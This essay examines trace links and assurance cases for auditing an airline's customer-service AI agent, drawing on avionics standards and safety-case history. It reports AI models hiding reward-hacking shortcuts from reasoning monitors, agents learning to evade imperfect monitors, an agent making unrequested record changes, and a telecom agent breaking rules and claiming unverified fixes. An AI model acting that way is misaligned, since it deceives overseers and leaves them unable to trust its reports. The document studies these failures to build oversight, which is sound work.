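Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes further details from Google's safety report. During training, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while solution features associated with shortcuts became 26% more common. If those features track the number of shortcuts, the model took about four times as many unmentioned shortcuts at the end of training as at the beginning. In a comparable run where the penalty could no longer affect the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the drop in mentions.

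The run was small, and none of Google's released models came from it, but it is a warning for anyone who plans to train an agent to cite clauses. If a missing or implausible citation lowers the agent's reward, the agent can avoid the penalty by acting differently or by writing a better citation, and writing a better citation is easier. A company that trains on citations should keep a separate set of blind judgments that never affects the training. Otherwise, it won't be able to tell whether the agent is behaving better or only writing better citations.

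### Whether the real reason matters

Someone could object that the airline doesn't need to know the agent's real reason. Nobody asks whether a refund clerk believes in the refund policy, and avionics reviewers link code to a requirement without asking what the programmer was thinking. An agent also may not have a single real reason. Liao and colleagues say that none of their measures establishes a unique path of reasoning inside the model.

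This objection seems right for judging past actions. If the agent refunded the correct amount to the correct card, after a permitted cancellation and with the passenger's consent, the refund complied with the policy regardless of what led the agent to issue it. An airline that counted such refunds as violations because it was suspicious of the model would no longer have a rule for judging them.

It works less well when the airline uses its record to decide what the agent may do unsupervised. Unlike the programmer's code, the agent can choose differently next time, and in the baggage task its correct choice depended on having the right evidence.

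Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, gives a further reason for caution. Baum considers an agent that earns reward for completing its task and pays a penalty when an imperfect monitor catches it breaking a safety rule. Breaking the rule pays whenever

reward with the violation − (chance of detection × penalty) > reward without it

Suppose an agent receives a reward of 10 for breaking a rule and 6 for following it, with a penalty of 20 if a monitor catches the violation. Breaking the rule has a higher expected reward if the monitor catches fewer than one violation in five. Baum argues that training with such rewards and penalties can lead an agent to treat safety rules as obstacles to get around rather than as evidence of what the people who wrote them wanted. More training could then make the agent better at evading the monitor.

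Such an agent would produce excellent links wherever it expected somebody to check them. Baum's analysis concerns incentives and doesn't show that any particular agent behaves this way. Still, it's a good reason to choose the sample at random and include tools the airline doesn't normally review. The airline can accept valid links as proof that past refunds complied, but it should also want replays before letting the agent make large refunds alone.

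### When the checking tool needs qualification

So far, people have checked the links. With thousands of runs a day, the airline will want a program to do most of the checking, and avionics has rules for when a developer may trust a program with such checks. DO-178C gives the criteria for whether a tool needs qualification, and a companion document, DO-330, explains how to qualify it.

*Tool Qualification Impacts* (2020), a paper from the Forum for Aeronautical Software, a user group of RTCA and EUROCAE, explains the main condition for qualifying a tool. Developers must qualify a tool if nobody verifies its output and it eliminates, reduces or automates a process that the standard requires. A compiler produces the code that runs on the aircraft, but it usually needs no qualification because the developers test that code afterwards.

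How much work qualification takes depends on the software level and on what a mistake by the tool could do. LDRA's *DO-330 Test Tool Qualification Technical Briefing* sets out the five tool qualification levels (TQLs):

| What a mistake by the tool could do | Level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insert an error | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| Miss an error, where developers drop other work because of the tool's results | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
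| Only miss an error | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

TQL-1 has 76 objectives and TQL-5 has 14. Most tools are at TQL-5, according to the Forum for Aeronautical Software.

By analogy, a model that links the airline's finished runs belongs in the last row, because it can overlook an unauthorised refund but can't make one. If the airline stopped its monthly refund audit because the links looked good, the model would move to the middle row. A program that filled in the card number itself, instead of checking the agent's choice, would belong in the row for tools that can insert an error.

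At TQL-5, developers don't have to provide evidence of how the tool was built. That seems to suit a language model, since nobody could trace its parameters to requirements. But the Forum for Aeronautical Software's *FTP1015* says that developers at this level should, where relevant, explain how they ensure that the tool is deterministic, so that the same input always gives the same output.

Language models are a poor fit for this kind of checking because the same prompt can give different results. *ESBMC* (2026), a survey of a program-verification tool and its combination with language models, lists several causes, including random sampling and unannounced updates by the supplier. It describes sensitivity to small changes in the prompt's wording as the hardest variation to deal with. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) argues that the two-way trace links in DO-178C assume deterministic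 behaviour, which a trained network doesn't provide.

The airline could fix the version and settings of its linking model, which would remove much of the variation, but the model would still make the same 141 mistakes in 1,000 every time. Repeatability matters in qualification because it lets engineers rely on a test result in future use. An engineer can read a short script and work out which other inputs it will handle in the same way, but no one could tell by inspecting the model whether it would still link clause 27.2 correctly after somebody reworded the clause.

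ELISA (2026), a project on the use of Linux in safety-critical systems, concluded in slides for a June 2026 workshop that AI tools need a human in the loop until the qualification standard changes. It also listed a draft standard, ISO 22440, which has an appendix on classifying and qualifying AI tools, and an aviation standard, ED-324/ARP6983, planned for the end of 2026.

### A simple checker behind the model

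The usual remedy is to let the model propose links and have something more trustworthy verify them. EASA, the European aviation regulator, took this position in a 2026 paper, stating that an AI tool may not need qualification if somebody fully and independently verifies its output. If people rely on the output without that check, the level of qualification should match the risk.

*DO-178C Traceability* uses the same reasoning to argue that the model in its Spec Kit extension needs no qualification, because people review the model's drafts. A certifier would instead rely on the extension's scripts, which have 711 automated tests.

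A script behind the model isn't enough on its own, though. When a tool's job is to find errors, the Forum for Aeronautical Software says that verifying its output has to include confirming the activity that the tool replaced. A script that finds clause 27.2 in the policy has confirmed that the clause exists, not that it governs this refund. The airline therefore has to divide up what each link claims:

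| Claim in the link record | Who can confirm it |
|---|---|
| Every write action has an entry | A script, from the log |
| The cited version of the clause was in force | A script, from the policy's history |
| The booking was less than 24 hours old | A script, from two timestamps |
| The refund went to the recorded card | A script, from the payment record |
| The passenger said yes to this change | A person |
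| The insurance covers the passenger's reason | A person |
| No clause allows this action | A person |

In avionics, the scripts would need to be qualified if nobody checked their results. That would mean meeting 14 objectives, which is manageable for a short program that compares timestamps.

A blind sample doesn't count as full verification. If people judge 300 of the airline's 30,000 links, nobody checks the other 29,700. An aircraft maker couldn't leave an unqualified model's output unchecked like this. The airline isn't bound by DO-330, so it can decide how many links to check for each tool. A person could confirm every link for contact changes and large refunds, and a sample of the rest. For the cancellation run, that person would mainly have to read the passenger's messages and the entry marked "none".

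## What trace links can prove in an assurance case

Once people have checked a month of links, the airline has to decide whether its agent may keep changing records without supervision. That decision requires an argument from the links to a conclusion about the agent. Engineers call such a structured argument, backed by evidence, an assurance case. If the conclusion is that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use, they also call it a safety case.

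### Claims, arguments and evidence

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) divides an assurance case into three parts: claims, evidence and arguments. A claim is a statement about the system that is either true or false, such as "the agent sends refunds to the right card". Evidence establishes facts, and for this claim it might be a script's comparison of each refund with the payment record. The argument explains why the evidence supports the claim. Here, the script covered every refund, and the right card is the one in the record. Most cases also list assumptions, which the argument needs but the evidence doesn't establish, such as that nobody had tampered with the payment record.

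Standards such as DO-178C mostly specify which evidence developers must produce. According to the NASA report *Understanding and Evaluating Assurance Cases*, the main novelty of an assurance case is that it makes the argument explicit. An avionics developer can submit a complete matrix of links without explaining why completeness makes the aircraft safer. The airline has no such standard for its agent, so it has to supply the reasoning itself. Slides by MITRE (2025), a US research organisation, rank assurance from weak to strong as bare assertion, accumulated evidence, and reasoned argument from evidence. A folder of 30,000 trace links is accumulated evidence, the middle level.

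Engineers often draw the case as a diagram in the Goal Structuring Notation (GSN). Rectangles hold the claims, which GSN calls goals, and circles hold the evidence, which it calls solutions. Parallelograms hold strategies, the ways that goals divide into smaller ones. Ovals hold assumptions and justifications, and rounded boxes hold context, such as the policy version. A small diamond under a goal marks one that nobody has supported yet. Arrows run from each goal down to whatever supports it.

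### A case for the airline's agent

The top claim should be narrow. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) recommends that the claim name the system and model versions, the tasks, the tools, who has authority over what, and how much risk is acceptable. If the passenger's cancellation happened in May, the airline's first attempt might be "In May, version 1 of the agent changed records only as the policy and the passengers instructed."

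The link record disproves this claim because no instruction called for or allowed the new phone number. Trace links provide their strongest evidence when they refute a claim like this one, since a single confirmed untraced change is enough, however many other changes have good links.

The airline then adds clause 31.1, which lets the agent change a contact record only if the passenger has asked for the change in the conversation. It also has the harness block any contact change without such a request. In June, the new version makes 30,000 changes to records. Written as a list, the GSN diagram for that month might be:

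- Goal 1: In June, version 2 of the agent changed records only as the policy and the passengers instructed.
  - Context: the model version, version 2 of the policy and the list of tools.
  - Strategy: argue that the log is complete, that an instruction allowed each logged change, and that the linking method would have exposed a change without one.
  - Goal 2: The log contains every change the agent made.
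    - Solution: a script matched the log with the change records that the databases keep themselves.
  - Goal 3: An instruction allowed each logged change, and the change met the conditions on it.
    - Solution: the link record, in which no entry is "none", and a blind review of a sample.
  - Goal 4: The linking method would have exposed an unauthorised change.
    - Solution: a test with 300 planted actions that no clause allowed. The method marked 291 of them "none".
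    - Assumption: real unauthorised changes are as easy to recognise as the planted ones.

Most of the weight rests on Goal 4. The test puts the rate at which the method invents a clause below about 5.2%. If the agent made *k* unauthorised changes in June and the method's errors are independent, the chance that it missed all of them is at most

0.052^*k*

That is about 5% for one change and 0.3% for two. A link record without a single "none" would therefore be surprising if the agent had made even two unauthorised changes. With a blanket permission such as the imagined clause 41, the 0.052 would become 1 and the same record would prove nothing.

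The assumption under Goal 4 is the weak point because the planted actions are ordinary refunds and cancellations with their clauses removed, and a change prompted by a persuasive note could look quite different from these. If the method always misclassifies one kind of note as a passenger's request, it will miss every change prompted by that kind of note, whether there is one or 200.

### What the links leave open

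Suppose a thief who has stolen a passenger's password writes to the agent in her name and asks it to change her phone number. Clause 31.1 allows the change, the link to it is correct, and Goal 1 is true, but the thief still gets the security codes. The fault lies in the policy, which doesn't require the agent to confirm who is writing. Trace links can't show that a clause is sound, so the airline needs a separate claim, perhaps "the policy keeps security codes away from thieves", supported by a hazard analysis.

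The links also can't show that the agent took no unlogged action. The databases' own records can reveal such actions, but only in databases the airline controls. If the agent could send passengers' details to an outside website through a tool the harness didn't log, all the evidence for Goal 2 would look the same whether or not it did.

Rhodes and Kang (2026), in *Proof of Execution*, propose a tamper-evident record that lets a checker reconstruct the run and confirm that each step was authorised. But an unaltered log can still lack an action that bypassed it. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) describes a monitor that checks safety rules against an append-only store of all the agent's actions, and relies on that store being complete. The airline would need evidence that its own record is complete, such as proof that only the harness holds the passwords to the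 agent's tools.

Finally, Goal 1 is about June. The airline presumably cares more about July.

### What 456 telecom runs could establish

In *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance*, Huang (2026) works out which conclusions a set of recorded runs can support. The runs come from the telecom part of τ²-Bench, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the agent. Huang extracted 20 rules from the policy and the troubleshooting guide, linked each one to its source passage, and had people check them. A program then tested every run against every rule.

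One rule forbids the agent from restoring a phone line after a record has shown that the line's contract has ended. The rule applied in 32 runs, and the agent broke it in 30. The benchmark passed 22 of those 30 runs because it checks the outcome but not the steps that led to it.

Huang enters each requirement in a ledger, together with the kind of claim that somebody wants to make about it:

| Kind of claim | What it takes | Result for the telecom agent |
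|---|---|---|
| Exact | The requirement holds in every run, under stated assumptions | One prohibition, once a gate enforces it |
| Suite | In a named set of runs, the rule applied at least once and the agent never broke it | 7 of the 20 rules |
| Risk | The rate of violations is below a limit, with stated confidence, for a stated mix of tasks | None |

The airline's Goal 1 resembles a suite claim because it covers a named set of runs. The block on contact changes could support an exact claim if every such call passes through the harness and the harness can recognise a passenger's request. The second assumption is harder to defend than the telecom one, because recognising a request takes judgment, while the telecom gate only has to check the history for an ended contract.

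Huang replayed the 30 forbidden restorations through a gate, which rejected all of them. But nobody knows what the agent would have done after being refused, so the results for the agent without the gate don't apply to the agent with it. Huang treats any change of model, prompt or tools as a new system that needs its own evidence. By the same reasoning, the airline can't use the good links from May to support a claim about version 2.

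A risk claim takes more runs than it first seems. The agent kept to one rule, at most one tool call per message, in all 456 runs. If the runs were independent, this would put the rate of violations below 0.66% with 95% confidence. But the agent attempted each of 114 tasks four times, and repeated attempts at one task tend to go the same way. With only the 114 tasks as independent units, the limit is

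1 − 0.05^(1/114) ≈ 2.6%

The airline's 3,000 clean runs have the same weakness. If passengers bring only about 100 distinct kinds of request, a cautious upper limit on the failure rate would be about 3% rather than 0.1%.

Better measurements of the agent's success rate wouldn't solve this. If V means that the agent broke a rule and F means that it failed the task, then

P(V) ≤ P(F) + P(V and not F)

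More outcome tests improve only the airline's estimate of P(F). The other term covers successful runs in which the agent broke a rule, which someone has to look for directly. Huang trained a simple warning program on task outcomes, and it caught 161 of the 231 failed runs but none of the 30 forbidden restorations.

An agent can follow the rules and still make a mistake. In one run, the agent found that a customer had used 8.7 of 15 gigabytes, told them plenty was left, and later sold them another gigabyte for $2. It had checked the usage first, found out the price and stayed under the 2-gigabyte limit, as the rules required. A reviewer who linked the sale to those rules would find nothing wrong.

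Huang caught the sale with another check, which tests whether the facts behind an action are still true when the agent takes it. That check flagged 117 runs, mostly because the agent had declared a fault fixed without a test to support it. Together, the methods flagged 407 of the 456 runs. Huang warns that the other 49 are not evidence of compliance, since each method detects only the failures it was built to find.

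This is the closest published counterpart to the airline's case, because its evidence consists of individual actions checked against rules with known sources. But it works from the rules to the actions. No entry in the ledger requires each write action to have a clause that allows it, so a changed phone number would pass unless someone had already written a rule about phone numbers. The study also covers only one domain and an agent from early 2025, and Huang used simplified versions of several methods.

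### The Nimrod safety case

A British military aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had reached a hot pipe, probably after an overflow during in-flight refuelling. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the official inquiry, examined the safety case that engineers had completed the year before the fire. It concluded that a competent safety case would have identified the danger and prevented the loss.

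Its executive summary, reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, describes how three organisations failed to deal with the danger. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", but gave its customer the impression that it had finished. The unresolved hazards included H73, the fire risk from the hot pipe. The Ministry of Defence's project team then rated H73 "Tolerable". QinetiQ, the independent adviser, signed off the work without reading any of BAE's reports. Those involved widely assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years.

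Haddon-Cave (2017), the judge who had led the inquiry, later gave more details in a speech to nuclear engineers, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*. Haddon-Cave recalled that few people at the aircraft's home base knew the safety case existed, and listed a dozen faults common in military safety cases, including excessive length, equal attention to trivial and catastrophic hazards, and audits of the process instead of the substance. Some of the GSN diagrams were yards long, and Haddon-Cave warned of "a false comfort in complexity".

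Trace links could easily encourage the same habit. A record of 30,000 links looks thorough, but almost all of them concern ordinary refunds, and six contact changes marked "none" would be easy to miss among them. Similarly, BAE's documents recorded H73 as unresolved, but the people who approved the work didn't read them carefully. The airline should therefore put its untraced actions and undecidable clauses on the first page of the case.

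Haddon-Cave still calls safety cases "invaluable" and recommends reforming them. The organisation responsible should write them itself, keep them short and give the people who operate and maintain the equipment a major role. They should also be renamed "Risk Cases", because their purpose is to manage risk, not to assume safety. For the airline, this means involving customer-service and fraud staff, who probably know more than the agent's designers about why a thief would want a phone number changed.

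### Infusion pumps

The FDA turned to assurance cases after repeated problems with infusion pumps, including software errors, failed alarms and wrong doses. It began testing the idea in 2011. Its December 2014 guidance recommended that makers of new or modified pumps submit their safety evidence as an assurance case. Each new pump should have its own case, according to RAPS's *Tired of problems with infusion pumps*.

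The pump described earlier refuses a high rate until a nurse has entered it twice. A table of trace links would connect this measure to the hazard, the code and the test, but it would not record arguments about whether a second entry is enough. An assurance case would have to explain why it is, and a reviewer could object that a nurse who has misread the prescription will enter the same wrong number again.

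FDA's *Safety Assurance Case* (2014), which justifies the request to manufacturers, gives a further reason. Manufacturers who modify a pump tend to analyse only the part they changed. If a case for the whole pump already exists, they can use it to find effects elsewhere in the pump.

The same document records a dispute over the FDA's estimate that each case would take 112 hours. One commenter estimated 560 hours for an experienced team, based on ten hours for each of 56 hazards. Another surveyed manufacturers, whose estimates averaged almost 13 person-months and went as high as 36. The FDA replied that the 560 hours included work manufacturers already had to do, such as gathering data from product development. It declined to adjust its figure in response to the survey because the commenter hadn't explained how the manufacturers arrived at their estimates.

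The FDA added that it didn't intend to publish or tabulate the results of this collection. That leaves outsiders with little basis for judging whether pumps with assurance cases were safer than pumps without them.

### Thin evidence that assurance cases work

In research funded by NASA, Rinehart, Knight and Rowanhill (2015) presented twelve examples of assurance cases from a range of fields and reviewed the methods for evaluating them. Their 2017 report examined what it would mean for an assurance case to "work". Examples can show that engineers find a method usable, but to show that it prevents accidents, researchers would need to compare similar projects with and without it. There is still little evidence of this kind.

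Aviation software has a good safety record, but Graydon and Holloway write in *Planning the Unplanned Experiment* that little is known about whether the standards for such software "work". They held a workshop in May 2014 on how to find out. The good record might come from the standards, from careful engineers or from something else in aviation. The airline therefore can't use the safety record of aircraft software, which has trace links, as evidence that trace links will make an agent safe.

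It should also not reduce the whole case to one number. *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* found little evidence that any method for calculating confidence in a case gives trustworthy results. People who propose such methods usually offer an example with a plausible answer instead of an experiment. The calculation for Goal 4 has the same weakness. It is useful for showing how much depends on the planted actions, but it doesn't justify reporting "99.7% confidence that the agent is safe."

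Faulty reasoning in real safety cases often involves no mathematics. The argument that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years treats the absence of a past disaster as proof that the danger doesn't exist. Haddon-Cave also cites a list of seven traps by Tim Kelly of the University of York. One is to claim that all identified hazards have been acceptably mitigated and cite a hazard log where this is much less clear. The airline would fall into this trap if it claimed that every action had a governing instruction and cited a record full of links to a line about helping passengers.

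### Leveson's objection and the replies

*Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) describes Nancy Leveson as probably the most prominent critic of how engineers use safety cases. In papers such as *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2016), she argues that safety cases invite confirmation bias, because people who set out to argue that a system is safe look for evidence that it is and tend to overlook the rest. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) reports research suggesting that a case free of this bias is extremely difficult, perhaps impossible, to produce. The MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* describes a related problem at companies whose employees write elaborate arguments for safety but do little to make the system safe.

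The objection applies especially to trace links, because asking which clause supports an action is already a search for confirmation, and most policies are worded loosely enough that a motivated reader will find a supporting clause. Searching for untraced actions and unfulfilled instructions partly corrects for this, because the reviewer succeeds by finding a gap. The correction fails if the reviewer's manager blames the reviewer for every gap.

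Wilkinson, a safety consultant, replies that experienced practitioners understand these dangers and that mature regimes, such as the British one, have mostly dealt with them. The Nimrod safety case casts some doubt on this, since it was British and had an independent adviser, though the armed forces had required safety cases only since 2002, so their regime was hardly mature. But the adviser's failure shows that independence does little good if the reviewer doesn't read the evidence. The airline's blind review at least requires reviewers to look at the actions themselves.

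Another reply is to write the doubts into the case. In Assurance 2.0, a method developed by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, authors record possible reasons why a claim might be false, along with the evidence against it. They then have to answer each doubt or leave it visible. For the airline, the list might begin:

| Doubt about Goal 1 | Answer | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| The agent can reach a database without the harness | Only the harness holds the passwords, and the databases' own records match the log | Data sent to outsiders |
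| The linking method finds a clause for anything | It marked 291 of 300 planted actions "none" | Unauthorised changes that don't resemble the planted ones |
| The booking file gives the wrong booking time | None | Open |
| A "yes" in the conversation referred to something else | People read a sample of the conversations | The conversations nobody read |

This seems the better remedy, because a reader can see at once what the airline has left unanswered. How well it works still depends on who writes the list. The table leaves out the stolen password because Goal 1 would remain true even if a thief used it. A fraud investigator would probably raise it early, but as an objection to making that claim at all.

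### Cases that change with the agent

A traditional assurance case supports only the decision to put a system into service. Denney, Menzies and Pai note in their slides, *Dynamic Assurance Cases* (2023), that on this view, an argument that has to be updated after the system has been in use was invalid from the start. They are working on cases that engineers update during operation, using measured indicators of safety.

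Such updates are hard to avoid with agents, because the supplier may replace the model at any time. Lee and colleagues propose software that imports test and monitoring results into the case, with separate tools for validating the case and storing its approved versions.

*Towards Assurance Closure in AI-Native Large-Scale Agile Software Development* (2026) is a research agenda that poses, but does not solve, the problem of how a change could automatically invalidate old evidence and reduce what the agent may do until new evidence exists. The airline could do a simple version of this by hand. When the supplier replaces the model, the case for Goal 1 would lapse, and the agent would need a person's approval for contact changes and large refunds until someone has checked a new set of links.

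*Trust Is Not a Score* (2026) applies a similar rule to individual approvals. Each approval is valid only for the versions of the rule, component, input and output that the reviewer saw. If clause 31.1 changes on Tuesday, an approval from Monday no longer counts. The paper describes the minimum a policy should contain but doesn't test a working system.

Other recent work connects individual actions to assurance without building a full case. *Beyond Task Success* (2026) proposes a minimum set of evidence for every consequential action that changes something, and argues that a company can't properly support its claims about control without that evidence. *DEMM-Bench* (2026) scores whether the evidence about a single decision is sufficient, and measures how often a system claims too much as that evidence gets worse. Both could strengthen the link record under Goal 3, but neither explains how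 the airline can draw a conclusion about the agent from good records.

Some of the evidence also comes from AI. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) recommends that assurance cases for agents track evidence that AI tools have selected or produced, as well as delegated authority, changed assumptions and events that would invalidate the argument. A model wrote most of the airline's link record. If that model comes from the same supplier as the agent, one update could change both, and their agreement would then be weaker evidence than it was in June.

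Updating from operating data also carries a risk seen with the Nimrod. Every clean month makes the agent look safer, and after two years somebody will suggest that the checks are no longer needed. The airline can guard against this by deciding in advance which events will suspend the agent's authority, such as one confirmed untraced contact change, a mismatch between the log and a database, or a new model version. It's easier to agree on that list before the agent has a long clean record.

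## What tracing costs and where it pays

Tracing an agent's actions mostly takes people's time. It needs comparatively little computing, and little of the work delays the passenger.

### Costs before and during a run

The airline first has to write the clauses. Assuming its staff spend 30 minutes on each of the 120 clauses, including time to settle disagreements with colleagues, the rewrite takes 60 hours. Spread over a year with 1,000 runs a day, that is about 0.6 seconds per run. For a small airline with 20 runs a day, the same policy would take about 30 seconds per run.

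Having a program check each call against rules adds almost no delay. The Aegis gate takes a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, so checking the four write actions in the cancellation takes about 33 milliseconds. Nian and colleagues report that 99% of calls took no more than 23.1 milliseconds. False alarms take more time. At the 1.2% rate measured for Aegis, 4,000 write actions a day would produce 48 of them. If a person needs two minutes to clear each one, that takes 96 minutes a day, and 48 passengers have to wait.

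Asking a model to judge each step is much slower. Task Shield uses one model call to extract the instructions from a tool output, then another to score each instruction against each of the user's tasks. The passenger has two tasks, so an output containing one instruction takes three extra calls, and an output with none takes one. Only the booking file contains an instruction, so the twelve outputs in the cancellation would need 14 extra calls. Judging the agent's own twelve tool calls the same way would need another 36. At two seconds each, the 50 calls would add 100 seconds to the conversation, though a developer could shorten this by batching the scores. Jia and colleagues say the cost of model queries limited their experiments to one benchmark and one family of models.

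Storing the logs is cheap. If each run's log takes 200 kilobytes, 1,000 runs a day produce 73 gigabytes a year, which fits on a laptop. Protecting them costs more, because they contain passengers' messages, phone numbers and payment details.

### A budget for 1,000 runs a day

The airline can also make its links after the run, when nobody is waiting. Liu and colleagues timed several ways of recovering a link. One small model took 2.8 seconds, their ensemble of small models took 7.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 took 14.1. They ran the small models on a single graphics processor and Sonnet through its supplier's API, so the times measure how long a user would wait but don't show how much computing each method needs.

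The cheapest method can cost more overall if people have to correct its mistakes. The single small model found the right source for 57% of questions, compared with 64% for the ensemble. Over 14 links, the small model would save 64 seconds of computing but make about one more mistake. If a person spends two minutes correcting that mistake, the airline loses money.

The table below uses the ensemble's time and an assumed two minutes for a person to review a link. The three rows cover linking only the write actions, the write actions with their arguments, and every call with its arguments.

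| Links per run | Computing, one run | Review, one run | Computing, 1,000 runs | Full review, 1,000 runs | Review of 2% of runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 30 seconds | 8 minutes | 8 hours | 133 hours | 2.7 hours |
| 14 | 104 seconds | 28 minutes | 29 hours | 467 hours | 9.3 hours |
| 42 | 310 seconds | 84 minutes | 86 hours | 1,400 hours | 28 hours |

With 14 links per run, the computing would keep two graphics processors busy for part of each day. At an assumed $3 an hour per processor, that would cost less than $90 a day. Full review would take 58 people eight hours a day, or almost $19,000 a day at $40 an hour. With full review, an airline that bought an agent to save on customer-service staff would probably need more staff than before.

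A mixed plan takes much less review time. Suppose the agent makes a total of 20 contact changes and large refunds a day, with four links each. Reviewing all of those links takes one person 160 minutes a day, or 80 hours a month. Having two reviewers check a blind sample of 300 other links adds 20 hours, so the airline would need about 100 hours of review a month instead of 14,000.

### Is two minutes enough?

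The estimate of two minutes per link is a guess, and total review time rises in proportion to it. With 14 links per run, full review takes 117 hours a day if each link needs 30 seconds and 1,167 hours if each needs five minutes.

Some links take far longer. In *Understanding the Challenges of Deploying Live-Traceability Solutions*, Dearstyne, Rodriguez and Cleland-Huang (2023) examined one link between two requirements for a NASA data-processing unit. The text was full of abbreviations, and a researcher who knew traceability well needed about an hour to understand it. Dearstyne and her colleagues expect engineers who know the system to be much faster. An airline employee reading about a refund has an easier task still, though deciding whether a passenger's reason counts as illness could easily take more than two minutes.

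The closest measurement of people checking an agent's work comes from *DealsFlow* (2026), in which venture capital analysts assessed 20 funding applications by hand and with an agent's report. The report cut the average time per application from 44.7 minutes to 18.9, but about half of the remaining time (9.5 minutes) went on verifying and correcting what the agent had written. Only two analysts took part, and the test didn't compare their conclusions, so we can't tell whether the faster work was as good.

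Giving reviewers more time may not make them more accurate. *Second-Guessing in Tracing Tasks Considered Harmful?* (2018) reports that people who correct automatically produced links can leave the whole set less accurate than before. They tended to be wrong when they took unusually long for them over a link, or when they went back and reversed a decision. Slow decisions are probably wrong more often because the links are hard, so a time limit alone wouldn't help. The airline could instead treat a slow decision as a signal to ask a second person or reword the clause.

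### What trace links have done for software

The best evidence that trace links are useful comes from an experiment with 71 people, reported in Mäder and Egyed's *Do developers benefit from requirements traceability* (2015). Participants worked on real maintenance tasks from two existing software projects. They did half of the tasks with trace links and half without, and sketched their solutions on paper so that programming skill would matter less. With links, they were 24% faster on average and produced 50% more correct solutions. If "24% faster" means 24% less time, links cut the time per correct solution by about half (0.76 / 1.5).

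The effect is large, and it's hard to dismiss as an artefact of toy examples because the participants changed real projects. But they used links that already existed, so a company has to subtract the cost of making and maintaining links from the benefit.

In a follow-up, Rempel and Mäder looked at 24 medium-sized and large open-source projects. For each component, they measured how far the existing links supported a given development activity, and compared this with the number of defects. Mäder writes in *Grand Challenges of Traceability* (Antoniol, Cleland-Huang and colleagues, 2017) that traceability "significantly affects the defect rate". The comparison doesn't fully establish that effect, because a careful team is likely both to record its links and to make fewer mistakes. The earlier experiment doesn't have this problem, so the two studies together are stronger evidence than either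 alone.

### Incomplete links in regulated software

Makers of safety-critical software have a stronger reason to keep good links, since a regulator may ask for them, but many still don't. In *Strategic Traceability for Safety-Critical Projects*, Mäder, Jones and colleagues (2013) examined ten submissions to the FDA and found nine widespread problems that made it harder for the agency to judge the products' safety promptly.

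*Software and Systems Traceability for Safety-Critical Projects* (Cleland-Huang, Rayadurgam and colleagues, 2015) reports that almost all of the submissions had serious deficiencies, such as missing links, redundant links and links at the wrong level of detail, and that it was often hard to tell why a particular link existed. A later analysis of seven projects from the automotive, aviation, medical and space industries found similar faults.

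Cleland-Huang blames the regulators as well as the manufacturers. The guidelines call for links between almost every pair of document types and give weak reasons for each. Developers don't see the point and deliver only some of the links. Certifiers tend to accept the incomplete set, so everyone learns that the rest were optional. Developers often add the links late in the project, mainly to comply.

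The same could happen at the airline if it required all 42 links for every run, because its staff would soon learn which ones nobody reads. It would do better to ask for 14 and give a reason for each, such as "we record the source of the card number because a refund to the wrong card looks normal otherwise".

### A company that managed without

*When Traceability Goes Awry* (Fucci, Alégroth and Axelsson, 2022) describes a large telecommunications company with thousands of developers and millions of lines of code. Its testers felt that the quality of the products didn't match the effort they put into testing. The researchers wanted to find out which requirements had poor tests, but the requirements and tests weren't linked.

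The researchers tried to link the two through the company's issue reports but had to give up. The reports had a field for the code change that fixed the issue, but it was filled in for only about 10% of them. The developers also had a template for describing each change, with a place for the issue number. In a sample of 50 changes, automatic tools had filled in most of the templates, usually for purposes unrelated to the issues.

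Yet the company kept delivering complex software to satisfied customers. Fucci and colleagues conclude that the need for traceability "may have been overstated" and that companies should choose carefully which links to keep.

The case is weaker evidence against tracing than it first appears, because the missing links kept the company from diagnosing a quality problem. It does show that a large organisation can work around missing links for years, since people who have talked to each other for a decade know who changed what. But the airline's agent starts each conversation with only the text in front of it, so nobody can ask it a month later why it took an action.

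An agent will fill in a required field every time, so the field won't go unused, but the agent may fill it with boilerplate. A clause number that appears in every call only because the form requires one is no better than an empty field, and the problem is harder to notice.

### How links decay

Fucci and colleagues describe how even good links go out of date. One team changes a component to meet a new requirement, and the change also affects another team's components. The first team doesn't know about all of the second team's documents, so it leaves some of them unchanged. After many such changes, the links no longer describe the system.

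Links may also be missing from the start. *Traceability in the Wild* (Rath, Rendall and colleagues, 2018) reports that, on average, about 40% of code changes in six open-source projects were not linked to an issue. The share ranged from 4% in one project to 76% in another. In one case, the developer had tried to add the link but left a letter out of the issue's identifier. The projects had much the same tools, so the differences between them probably come from habit.

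According to Rempel's *Continuous Assessment of Software Traceability* (2016), the mistakes people make in links often go unnoticed, yet developers base important decisions on those links. *ReqToCode* (2026) says an outdated link is worse than none when it misleads a developer about how the system works. Software can automate part of the upkeep, but a person still has to verify the result. *R2Code* (2026) describes missing and outdated links as frequent, so newer tools have evidently not solved the problem.

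Trace links for an agent run have the advantage of staying correct, because the run's actions never change once it is over and each link records the version of the clause that was in force. A link from last May's refund to clause 27.1, version 1, will be as correct in ten years as it is today.

At the airline, everything that produces the links can become outdated. If staff add a clause about refunds in vouchers, somebody has to update the table of clauses that can govern each tool, the scripts that check refunds and perhaps the instructions for the linking model. An outdated table will cause the harness to reject valid voucher refunds, and an outdated script may approve refunds under a rule that no longer exists.

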